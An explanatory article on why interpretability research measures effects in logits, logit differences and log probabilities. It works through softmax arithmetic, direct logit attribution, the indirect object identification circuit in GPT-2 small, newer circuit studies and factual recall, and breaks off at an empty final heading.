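# Why interpretability researchers work with logits and log probabilities rather than raw probabilities

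## From a model's internal sum to a probability

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network arrives at those probabilities, including which internal parts make a given word more or less likely, and by how much. Researchers usually measure these effects in logits (the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities), differences between two logits, or logarithms of probabilities, rather than in probabilities themselves. They do this partly because transformers, the architecture behind almost all current language models, build up their scores by addition, and partly because of how the final step of the calculation turns those scores into probabilities.

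### From text to scores

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers often studied in early interpretability work, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens; newer models often have far more. At each position in the text, the model predicts the next token by giving every token in the vocabulary a score, and these scores determine each token's probability. After "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a book to", a good model should give most of the probability to "Mary", a little to "John", and some to words such as "the".

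The model looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the length of this vector in GPT-2 small as 768 entries. The model then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps for each position and adds to throughout the calculation.

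The layers come next. GPT-2 small has twelve, each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, and brings information from the heavily weighted positions to the current one. Heads are the only parts that move information between positions, so if the last position in the example contains the information that Mary appeared in the sentence, a head must have moved it there. The MLP works on one position at a time. It maps the residual stream to a longer list of numbers, the neurons (3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small), applies a non-linear function to each, and maps the result back to 768 numbers.

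Neither part overwrites the residual stream. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the final vector is a plain sum:

$$h = h^{(0)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left( a^{(l)} + m^{(l)} \right)$$

Here $h^{(0)}$ is the starting vector, $a^{(l)}$ is the output of the attention heads in layer $l$, and $m^{(l)}$ is the output of that layer's MLP. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers this way. It also shows that an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, even though programmers usually write it as one large matrix multiplication. The paper's experiments covered only toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but the sum follows from the architecture, so it holds for large models too.

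The model computes the scores from the residual stream in two steps. The first, final normalisation, rescales the residual stream to a standard size. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned amounts. RMSNorm, which the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. The division is nonlinear because the divisor depends on the whole vector, and some neurons affect the output mainly by changing that divisor. We call the normalised vector $z$.

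The unembedding then turns $z$ into logits. It is a matrix that holds one learned vector $u_t$ for each token $t$, and the logit is the dot product of the two:

$$\text{logit}_t = z \cdot u_t$$

A vector's dot product with a sum equals the sum of its dot products with each term, so researchers can split a logit among the attention heads and MLPs that contributed to it, once they have decided how to handle the normalisation.

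### From scores to probabilities

A logit in a standard model can be any real number, positive or negative, and a full set of logits does not add up to anything in particular. The softmax turns the set into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and divides by the total, which makes them sum to 1:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{\text{logit}_t}}{\sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s}}$$

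Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives the log probability. The division becomes a subtraction:

$$\log P(t) = \text{logit}_t - C, \qquad C = \log \sum_s e^{\text{logit}_s}$$

The quantity $C$ is the log normaliser. It varies with position in the text, but at any one position it is the same for every token.

Suppose the vocabulary holds only three tokens, and the logits after "gave a book to" are 5 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 1 for "the". The exponentials of these logits add up to about 158.5, and the log normaliser is the logarithm of that sum, about 5.066.

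| Token | Logit | Exponential | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 5 | 148.4 | 0.936 | −0.066 |
| John | 2 | 7.4 | 0.047 | −3.066 |
| the | 1 | 2.7 | 0.017 | −4.066 |

Because $C$ contains every logit, a token's probability can change even when its own logit doesn't. If a change inside the model raises the logit of "the" from 1 to 3 and leaves the other two alone, the log normaliser rises to 5.170. Mary's probability drops from 0.936 to 0.844 and its log probability from −0.066 to −0.170, although its logit is still 5. A researcher who looked only at Mary's probability might conclude that the change had lowered Mary's logit, when it had instead raised the logit of "the".

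### Why one logit alone has no fixed zero

Adding 10 to all three logits in the table raises them to 15, 12 and 11 but leaves the probabilities at 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Every exponential grows by the same factor, $e^{10}$, and so does their total, so the factor cancels in the division. The log probabilities do not change either, because the log normaliser also rises by 10.

*AutoTool* (2025), a paper on how language models select software tools, includes a proof that two sets of logits give the same probabilities only if they differ by a constant. The probabilities therefore determine the logits except for a constant added to all of them.

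Engineers can use this freedom in real models. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) compressed the unembedding by storing its weights at low precision. They first subtracted the same vector from every token's entry, which shifts all the logits at a position by an equal amount. In six of the seven models they tested, the shifted version reproduced the original's predictions to within a divergence of about one part in a billion. The seventh, Gemma 4, needed a correction because it passes its logits through a hyperbolic tangent to keep them within a cap. This function turns an equal shift into different shifts for large and small logits, so only a shift made after it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

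Mary's logit of 5 is therefore uninformative unless the other logits are known. Similarly, a head that raised Mary's logit by 2 may have raised every logit by 2, leaving the prediction unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call using a single raw logit "somewhat unprincipled" for this reason, but add that it tends to work in practice. One remedy is to subtract the average logit from each, so that their mean is zero. TransformerLens, a software library many interpretability researchers use, sets up its models this way by default. In the example, the average is 2.67 and the centred logits are 2.33, −0.67 and −1.67. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out that centring the log probabilities gives the same result, which is useful when a company discloses log probabilities but not logits.

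The more common remedy is to compare two tokens. Subtract one log probability from another and the log normaliser drops out:

$$\log P(\text{Mary}) - \log P(\text{John}) = (5 - C) - (2 - C) = 3$$

The logit difference equals the difference in log probabilities, here 3. This number is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities: $e^3$ is about 20, and 0.936 is about 20 times 0.047. In the notation above, the difference is $z \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$, a dot product with a fixed direction. The method in *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) is built on this identity because the difference is exactly linear in the normalised residual stream, while each log probability is not.

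The difference between two tokens' logits contains no information about any third token. If the logits were −5 for "Mary", −8 for "John" and 1 for "the", the difference between "Mary" and "John" would be 3, but the probability of "Mary" would be about 0.0025, and the model would almost always continue with "the".

### Equal steps in logits, unequal steps in probability

With only two tokens, the softmax reduces to a function of their logit difference $d$. The probability of the first token is

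$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. The table shows how the probability changes when the difference rises by 2 from three starting points.

| Logit difference | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|
| −7 to −5 | 0.0009 to 0.0067 | −7.001 to −5.007 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.27 to 0.73 | −1.313 to −0.313 |
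| 5 to 7 | 0.9933 to 0.9991 | −0.0067 to −0.0009 |

The same step in logits raises the probability by 46 percentage points in the middle row and by about 0.6 in the bottom row, some eighty times less. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly warn that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the token started. The slope of the curve is $P(1-P)$, which peaks at a quarter when $P = 1/2$ and approaches 0 as the probability approaches 0 or 1, a flattening that researchers call saturation.

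The slope of a token's log probability with respect to its logit is $1 - P$, so log probability saturates only as $P$ approaches 1. For an unlikely token, the log probability follows the logit almost one for one, as the top row shows, and is a good substitute. For a nearly certain token, it hardly moves as the logit changes, so it is a poor substitute.

Whether saturation is a defect depends on the question. For someone reading the model's output, the difference between 0.9933 and 0.9991 is small, and a measure should show it as small. Saturation is a problem when asking what a particular head contributed, because the head may have added the same vector in all three rows and still changed the probability by very different amounts. The odds, meaning the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's, grow by the same factor in every row, $e^2$, or about 7.4. In the bottom row, the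 second token's probability falls from about one in 150 to about one in 1,100.

### The older meaning of "logit"

Statisticians used the word before machine-learning researchers did, and in a narrower sense. For an event with probability $p$, the logit is the logarithm of the odds:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit is the inverse of the logistic function. An event with an even chance has a logit of 0, more likely events have positive logits, and less likely events have negative ones. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, treats the logit as a weighted sum of the inputs. The last step of a language model extends the same idea to tens of thousands of possible outcomes.

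The two senses of "logit" only partly coincide. When there are just two tokens, the statistician's logit for the first equals the logit difference between them. With more tokens, it equals the token's raw logit minus the log of the sum of the exponentials of all the other tokens' logits. For Mary, whose raw logit is 5, the statistical logit is 5 − 2.31, or about 2.69. Both numbers describe the same prediction, but only the statistical logit has a meaningful zero. Interpretability papers usually avoid confusion by using "logit" for the raw score and "log-odds" for the log of the ratio between an outcome's probability and that of its alternative. When the alternative is one particular token, as with Mary against John, the log-odds equal the logit difference.

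### Training also works on the log scale

Developers train language models to minimise cross-entropy loss. At each position the loss is the negative log probability of the token that came next, and the training program averages it over many positions and texts. The example model's loss is 0.066 if the next word is "Mary" and 3.066 if it is "John". These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats at every position.

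The loss for one token minus the loss for another is their logit difference with the sign reversed, because the log normaliser cancels as it did above. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) note this in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, a paper on why language models miscount the letters in words. Mary's logit is 3 higher than John's, so John's loss is 3 nats higher than Mary's. A logit difference is therefore already in the unit of the training objective.

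The loss also explains why logits have no fixed zero point. Its slope with respect to each logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the correct one. When "Mary" is correct, the three slopes are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017, which add up to zero. Training pushes Mary's logit up and the others down, but the loss doesn't push all of them in the same direction, so their average depends on the rest of the training process.

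Elhage and colleagues describe the simplest case of a network that learns logarithms in this way, a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. Its output depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is make its logits approximate the log of how often each token follows that one in the training text. For example, the logit for "Obama" is high after "Barack". In a full-sized model, this direct path from embedding to unembedding is still one term of the sum, and the heads and MLPs add corrections to it on the same logarithmic scale.

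Each of the three quantities therefore has a useful property. The logit is linear in the normalised residual stream, but its zero is arbitrary. The log probability is normalised, so it takes every other token's logit into account, but it is not linear because the log normaliser is a curved function of the same vector. The probability is also normalised, and it is the chance of getting the token when sampling from the model's output without adjustment. Datta and colleagues report two measures for this reason. They use a logit difference to trace how the preference for the right letter count builds up inside the model, and a difference between two probabilities to show how far ahead the wrong answer ends up.

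## Which attention heads name the right person: indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The example of Mary, John and the shop is a case of indirect object identification (IOI), a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. In a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause. They generated the prompts from 15 templates with random places, objects and single-token names. A short procedure solves every prompt: list the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues wanted to find out which of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads carry out something like this procedure.

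### Scoring one name against the other

Wang and colleagues measured the model's performance in two ways over 100,000 prompts. The logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's, averaged 3.56, while the probability of the right name averaged only 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John", so when "Mary" has 49% of the probability, "John" has about 1.4%. The rest, roughly half, goes to other tokens, such as "the".

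The model ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of the prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for GPT-2 small on the same task. The two figures come from different sets of prompts and may also use different criteria for success, since the model can rank the right name above the wrong one but rank another word, such as "the", above both.

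The main text of *Interpretability in the Wild* defines both measures without arguing for either, then uses the logit difference to trace the responsible heads. The logit difference suits this task because it measures only the model's choice between the two names, which is the behavior under study. The probability of "Mary" also depends on how much probability the model assigns to a name coming next.

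Two variations on the prompts show how differently the logit difference and the probability can respond to the same change. In the first, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned John once more. The average logit difference hardly moved, from 3.55 to 3.64, but the probability of "Mary" rose from 49% to 59%. The probability of "John" was already very low, so most of those ten points must have come from other words. In the second variation, the extra sentence mentioned Mary, so both names appeared twice and the rule of discarding repeated names no longer worked. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name a higher logit on 23% of the prompts. The probability of "Mary" fell to 36%. Someone who looked only at the probabilities would see a rise of 10 points and a fall of 13, and might take them for effects of similar size, even though only the second variation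 had much effect on the choice between the names.

### Splitting the difference among heads and MLPs

The logit difference has a second advantage, which is that researchers can divide it among the model's components. The technique is called direct logit attribution. It starts from the fact that the residual stream at the last position is a sum. Write $c_i$ for the vector that component $i$ adds there, where a component is a single attention head or a whole MLP layer:

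$$h = h^{(0)} + \sum_i c_i$$

(Each attention layer in GPT-2 also adds a constant vector that belongs to no particular head. It can have a term of its own.)

Next comes final normalisation, which in GPT-2 is LayerNorm. Write $\bar{h}$ for the mean of the entries of $h$, $\sigma$ for their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ for the learned scale and shift:

$$z = \gamma \odot \frac{h - \bar{h}}{\sigma} + \beta$$

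The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Most of these operations can be applied to each term of a sum separately. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so we can subtract each component's own mean from its vector. Multiplying by $\gamma$ also acts on each term separately, and $\beta$ is a constant. But the divisor $\sigma$ depends on all the components together, so direct logit attribution measures $\sigma$ during the run and then treats it as a fixed number.

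The unembedding then gives the logit difference as $z \cdot d$, where $d = u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}}$. Substituting the expression for $z$ and multiplying out gives

$$\text{logit}_{\text{Mary}} - \text{logit}_{\text{John}} = \beta \cdot d + \frac{(h^{(0)} - \bar{h}^{(0)}) \cdot w}{\sigma} + \sum_i \frac{(c_i - \bar{c}_i) \cdot w}{\sigma}, \qquad w = \gamma \odot d$$

Each term in the last sum is one component's direct contribution, measured in nats. It is positive if the component pushed the model towards "Mary" and negative if it pushed towards "John". The formula is shorter for a model with RMSNorm, because there is no mean to subtract and usually no shift.

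For the run in which $\sigma$ was measured, the terms add up to the model's logit difference, apart from rounding. They only approximate the effect of removing a component, because its removal would also change $\sigma$. This error matters most for certain neurons that act mainly through the normalisation. Within one prompt, every component's term is divided by the same $\sigma$, so $\sigma$ doesn't affect how the components rank or their shares of the total.

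The method grew out of the framework of Elhage and colleagues, who expanded the logits of small attention-only models into a sum of paths from the input tokens to the output. They showed how much one head added to the logit of each next token in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. They called this contribution to a single raw logit the head's logit effect, and they left out layer normalisation. They contrasted their approach with the blogger nostalgebraist's logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the model. The logit lens gives a running total after each layer, while the sum over paths also separates the contributions of heads within a layer.

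### A worked example

Suppose a model has three heads and one MLP, which together produce the logits from the earlier example, 5 for "Mary", 2 for "John" and 1 for "the". The starting vector and the constants contribute nothing, and the vocabulary has no other tokens. The table shows what each component adds to each logit with the normalisation held fixed. The last column shows how far the probability of "Mary" drops from 0.936 when only that component is missing.

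| Component | Mary | John | the | Mary minus John | Drop in P(Mary) without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.662 |
| Head B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.092 |
| Head C | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −0.042 |
| MLP | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.021 |
| Sum of the column | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.734 |

Head A adds 3.5 to the logit difference, Head C subtracts 1 and the MLP adds 0.5, which gives the model's actual logit difference of 3. Each component's contribution is the same regardless of the order in which they are counted.

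The probabilities do not add up in this way. The four drops total 0.734, but the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.936. With all four components missing, the three logits would be equal and each token would have a probability of one third, so the increase from all four together is 0.603, which also differs from the total of the drops.

A component's effect on the probability depends on which others are already present. If Head B is added first, it raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.333 to 0.468, a gain of 0.135. If it is added straight after Head A, it raises the probability from 0.954 to 0.968, a gain of 0.015. If it is added last, the gain is 0.092. In each case, the head adds 2 to the same two logits. A researcher who wants to divide the probability among components must therefore choose a rule, such as an order or an average over orders, and the model's arithmetic does not determine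 which rule to use. Log probability has the same problem because the log normaliser depends on all the components together.

The logit difference leaves out any effect that a head has equally on both names. Head B raises both names' logits by 2, so it contributes zero to the difference, even though "Mary" would lose 9 percentage points without it. The part of its output that reaches the logits is perpendicular to the direction that separates the names. A head in GPT-2 small that made names in general more likely after "gave a drink to" would also score zero.

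The logit difference between two names is usually the right measure for studying how the model picks the right name. Wang and colleagues also designed their experiments to isolate the choice between names. When they switched a head off, they replaced its output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. The average keeps the information that a name should come next and removes the information about which name. For a study of why the model produces a name at all, the logit difference between two names would be the wrong measure, and the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "the" would be better.

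### The heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues found the heads with a related experiment, path patching, and used projections onto the unembedding vectors as a check. For each head, they ran the model on an IOI sentence and replaced the head's output with the one it produced for a sentence with three other names. They let the replacement affect the logits through the residual stream and later MLPs, but not through other attention heads. They then measured how much the average logit difference changed. Their "direct" effects therefore include effects through later MLPs, which direct logit attribution excludes.

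Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) At the last position, these heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention weight on the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads, because they seemed to copy whichever name they attended to.

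Two further tests supported this. First, the researchers took the dot product of each head's output with the unembedding vector of each name. The more attention weight a head put on a name, the more it added in the direction of that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. They did not scale these products for the final normalisation, but reported that approximate corrections gave similar results. Second, they calculated what each head would add to the logits if it attended only to one name, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. The name was in the top five in over 95% of cases for the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

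Heads 10.7 and 11.10 had the opposite effect. Replacing their outputs raised the logit difference, so they normally lower the right name's logit relative to the other. They also attend to names, but their output lowers the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues repeated the copying test with the sign reversed, these heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction incurs a large training loss. A signed measure makes these heads easy to describe, because their contributions are negative terms in the same sum as the name movers' positive ones. Later work on activation patching found that whether an experiment detects them at all can depend on the metric.

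### Direct and indirect effects

Name movers need information from earlier heads to pick out the right name. Each attention head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can draw on, and it puts the most weight on the positions whose keys best match the query. Wang and colleagues found four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, that change the name movers' queries so that the name movers put less weight on "John". They called these S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John. Replacing these heads' outputs only along the path to the name movers' queries significantly reduced the logit difference.

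Direct logit attribution assigns low scores to S-inhibition heads. It measures how far a head's output points along the direction that separates "Mary" from "John", but an S-inhibition head affects the result by changing where a later head, the name mover, attends. The method therefore attributes the result to the name mover. An effect that a component has by changing a later component is called an indirect effect.

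Some other heads in the circuit detect that "John" has occurred before. They do this at the position of the second "John", several tokens before the end of the sentence. Their outputs go into that position's residual stream, so they are not terms in the last position's sum, and a list of direct contributions would miss them. The S-inhibition heads carry their information to the last position. When Wang and colleagues altered what the earlier heads passed on about the position of the first "John", they saw at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads.

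The account has 26 heads in seven groups. With every other head replaced by its average, those 26 produced 87% of the full model's logit difference, or about 3.1 instead of 3.56. This 13% drop in logit difference cuts the odds of "Mary" over "John" by more than a third, from about 35 to 1 to about 22 to 1. The account is also incomplete. A computer search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference, and some backup heads replace the name movers only when the name movers are removed. The study did not explain the MLPs either, although the model could no longer do the task when Wang and colleagues switched off all the MLPs after the first layer.

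### The same sum in newer models

GPT-2 small was already an old model in 2022, and three heads are an unusually short list. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, applied the same decomposition to models with three to four billion parameters. Their prompts contain a series of labelled sentences, such as a complaint about a restaurant followed by "bar" and a pleasant evening followed by "foo", and then a new sentence for the model to label. The labels have no relevant meaning, so the model must infer what they stand for from the prompt. Their score, the margin, is the log probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. For one-token labels, this is the logit difference.

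These models use RMSNorm, so Gao and Gao's formula has the shorter form. They divide each component's projection by the root mean square of the final residual stream and add the results. The total differed from the model's own margin by an average of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. They ran the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, so rounding may account for much of that difference. The match shows that the contributions add up correctly, but not that a particular set of heads would be enough to do the task. Gao and Gao tested that separately by replacing the other heads' outputs.

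Credit was spread over far more heads than in the IOI task. Flipping the class, so that the other label became correct, changed the margin in Qwen3-4B by 1.33 nats. Fourteen heads accounted for half of the direct part of this change, and 46 accounted for 80%. In SmolLM3 the numbers were 8 and 45. Qwen has 1,152 heads, so 46 is a small fraction, but no single head contributed more than 0.2 nats, and removing any one made little difference. Only an additive measure would let a researcher add up so many small effects and check that nothing is missing.

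Gao and Gao also found heads that work against the answer, which they compare with the negative name movers. Switching off 24 of these in Qwen raised the margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it, while switching off 24 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.22. Without the negative heads, the model was biased towards whichever label came last in the prompt. So in this task the negative heads correct a specific bias, a more definite function than the hedging Wang and colleagues guessed at.

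Direct and indirect effects also differed in Qwen. About ninety heads in its upper layers, the readers, look up the labels of matching sentences, but heads in the last six layers directly add most of the margin. On an ordinary prompt with a margin of 0.68 nats, attention in those six layers contributed 0.66 directly, while attention in the nine layers before them, where most of the lookup takes place, contributed 0.14. Direct attribution alone would therefore make the lookup seem unimportant. To measure its full effect, Gao and Gao took the outputs of twenty readers from one prompt and put them into another in which one example sentence belonged to the other class. With one type of label, this accounted for 1.08 nats of a total difference of 1.80. They then held the inputs of later components at their original values, one group at a time, and found that a quarter of the readers' effect passed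 through late attention heads, about 40% through late MLPs, and the remaining third or so straight to the logits. The same test in Llama-3.2-3B showed no such relay, so how much direct attribution leaves out varies from model to model.

Researchers have also used direct attribution to decide where to intervene. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which the operator's system message conflicts with the user's message, for instance because one asks for an answer in English and the other in French. A head's output is a weighted sum of vectors from the positions it attends to, so they could split each head's contribution by prompt token. In heads where the user's instruction added clearly more than the operator's to the logit of the model's first output token, they strengthened the operator's vectors and weakened the user's.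 On one set of prompts, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-70B followed the operator from 4.9% to 92.0%. The result suggests that the attributions identified useful heads, even though Zeng and colleagues ignored layer normalisation and scored a single raw logit. But changing a head's output also changes what later components do with it, so the improvement may not have come through the direct contributions they measured.

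Anthropic's attribution graphs extend the method to indirect effects by repeating the split at every step. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs from features. Features are learned units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and only a few are active at a time. They did this for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they then held the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation steps fixed. They also added a correction for whatever the features failed to reproduce, so that the output matched the original model's exactly.

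Once those quantities are fixed, each output logit is a sum of contributions from features, input tokens and corrections. The same is true of the input to each feature, up to the threshold at which the feature becomes active. These contributions are the edges of the graph, and the weight of an edge from a feature is the feature's activation times a constant. Edges that end at an output logit are direct contributions, as defined in the derivation above. An indirect effect is a path of several edges. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Paths run from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, then to features that promote "DAG", and then to its logit.

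A full graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the parts that most influence the logits. Their default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. They measure influence in logits but use probability to choose which predictions to test. They tested how often the feature-based version of the 18-layer model, without the corrections, picked the same next token as the original. They used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, because more certain ones were too easy, and the two models agreed on about half of them. This is a reason to be cautious about the graphs, because a network that needs corrections to match the original's output may also reach it by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues therefore altered features to check whether the model responded as the graphs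 predicted. It generally did, with some deviations.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made circuit tracing available for models with public weights. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effect of each active feature and input token on each output logit.

Because the attention weights are held fixed, the graphs show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. In the acronym example, "National" had almost no influence on the logit, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small also act mainly by changing attention, so a graph of this kind for an IOI prompt would show "Mary" reaching the last position but not what kept "John" from reaching it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added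 a method that explains the attention weights in terms of interactions between features.

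## How separate pieces of evidence add up: recalling a fact

The IOI task isolates a choice between two names, but most predictions depend on several kinds of information. To complete "The Colosseum is in the country of", a model can use the subject, which is associated with Italy, Rome and ruins, and the relation, which requires the name of a country. "Italy" fits both. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) traced how models combine the two and found several groups of heads and MLPs that each raise the logit of "Italy". Most of these groups also raise the logits of wrong answers, and the right answer's logit is clearly the highest only after the model adds all the contributions together.

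### Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "has the capital city of", and kept only prompts for which the right answer had one of the ten highest logits, usually the highest. For each prompt they listed two sets of wrong answers, one of other things associated with the subject and one of other possible answers to the relation.

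On the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" had the highest logit, followed by "Albania" and then "Rome". "Egypt" was 14th and "ancient" 34th. A mechanism that looked up only the requested fact would not explain why "Albania" and "Rome" ranked just behind "Italy". The ranking looks more like the result of two overlapping lists, one of countries and one of words related to the Colosseum.

To find where each list came from, the researchers extended direct logit attribution to individual source tokens, the same split that Zeng and colleagues used for conflicting instructions. For the logit of token $t$, it is

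$$\text{contribution of the head to } t = \sum_k \alpha_k \, \frac{v_k \cdot w_t}{\sigma}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the head's attention weight on position $k$, and $v_k$ is the vector it computes from that position, minus its mean. As before, $\sigma$ is the fixed divisor, and $w_t$ is the token's unembedding vector multiplied by the learned scale. The researchers summed the terms for the subject's tokens and the terms for the relation's tokens separately. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) later used a similar split to study how much heads draw from the tokens of a named entity.

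Chughtai and colleagues classed a head as a subject head if its average contribution to the right answer from the subject's tokens was more than ten times its contribution from the relation's tokens. If the ratio was reversed, they classed it as a relation head. They called the heads in between mixed heads, and acknowledged that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

Subject heads add facts about the subject whether or not those facts answer the prompt. One raised the logit of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the correct answer was his country. Relation heads raise many answers of the right type, largely regardless of the subject. For the Eiffel Tower, the strongest relation head raised "England" and "Netherlands" more than "France". The MLPs at the last position also raised countries in general. Their combined output favoured Niger, Burkina Faso and Georgia, and "France" was not among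 its top fifty tokens.

Across all the prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares exclude several components that lowered the logit. The researchers measured the logit relative to the average logit over the vocabulary. A logit difference between two countries would have hidden most of the relation heads' contribution, because these heads raise the logits of both countries. Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the IOI study's use of the logit difference between two names.

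They also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits while leaving its effects on later components in place. The table gives the average loss on the seven prompts ending in "is in the country of" and the probability of the right answer that corresponds to that loss.

| Direct contribution removed | Loss (nats) | Corresponding probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| MLPs | 1.57 | 0.21 |
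| Subject heads | 1.79 | 0.17 |
| Mixed heads | 2.42 | 0.09 |
| Relation heads | 4.13 | 0.02 |

Every group mattered for this relation, but their relative importance differed between relations. For sports, removing the subject heads raised the loss by only 17%, and for the main nutrient in a food, removing the relation heads raised it by 11%. The dataset is small, and the proportions probably don't carry over to other models. Chughtai and colleagues found the same three kinds of head in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that recall depends mostly on MLP layers in Llama models and on early attention layers in Qwen models.

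### Two weak sources and one strong answer

Suppose "Italy", "Rome" and "France" are the only possible tokens and each starts with a logit of 0. The subject adds 2 to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation adds 2 to "Italy" and "France".

| Sources used | Logits (Italy, Rome, France) | P(Italy) | P(Rome) | P(France) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Subject only | 2, 2, 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
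| Relation only | 2, 0, 2 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Both | 4, 2, 2 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Either source alone leaves "Italy" tied with a wrong answer. Together they give it a probability of 0.79, more than seven times that of either wrong answer. Averaging the two sources' probabilities would leave "Italy" at 0.47, because an average can't exceed the larger of the two values.

No single logit difference would show both the subject's contribution and the relation's, because the relation doesn't affect the difference between "Italy" and "France", and the subject doesn't affect the difference between "Italy" and "Rome".

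Two mixed heads in Pythia-2.8b show the same pattern on a smaller scale. The table gives their contributions on the Colosseum prompt. The number before the point in each head's label is its layer.

| Head and source | Italy | Rome | Italy minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.22, from the subject | 0.960 | 0.722 | 0.238 |
| 23.22, from the relation | 0.304 | 0.220 | 0.084 |
| 26.8, from the subject | 0.963 | 1.110 | −0.147 |
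| 26.8, from the relation | 0.109 | 0.095 | 0.014 |
| Sum | 2.336 | 2.147 | 0.189 |

Head 26.8 alone would favour "Rome". Adding head 23.22 makes the sum favour "Italy", but only by a factor of about 1.2. Other components, including the relation heads and MLPs that raise countries in general, supply the rest of the lead. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that training favours this arrangement because many simple mechanisms are easier to learn than one long chain of steps. They add that raising a few wrong answers does little harm as long as the right answer ends up well ahead, because the softmax magnifies the gap.

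### Why evidence adds on the log scale

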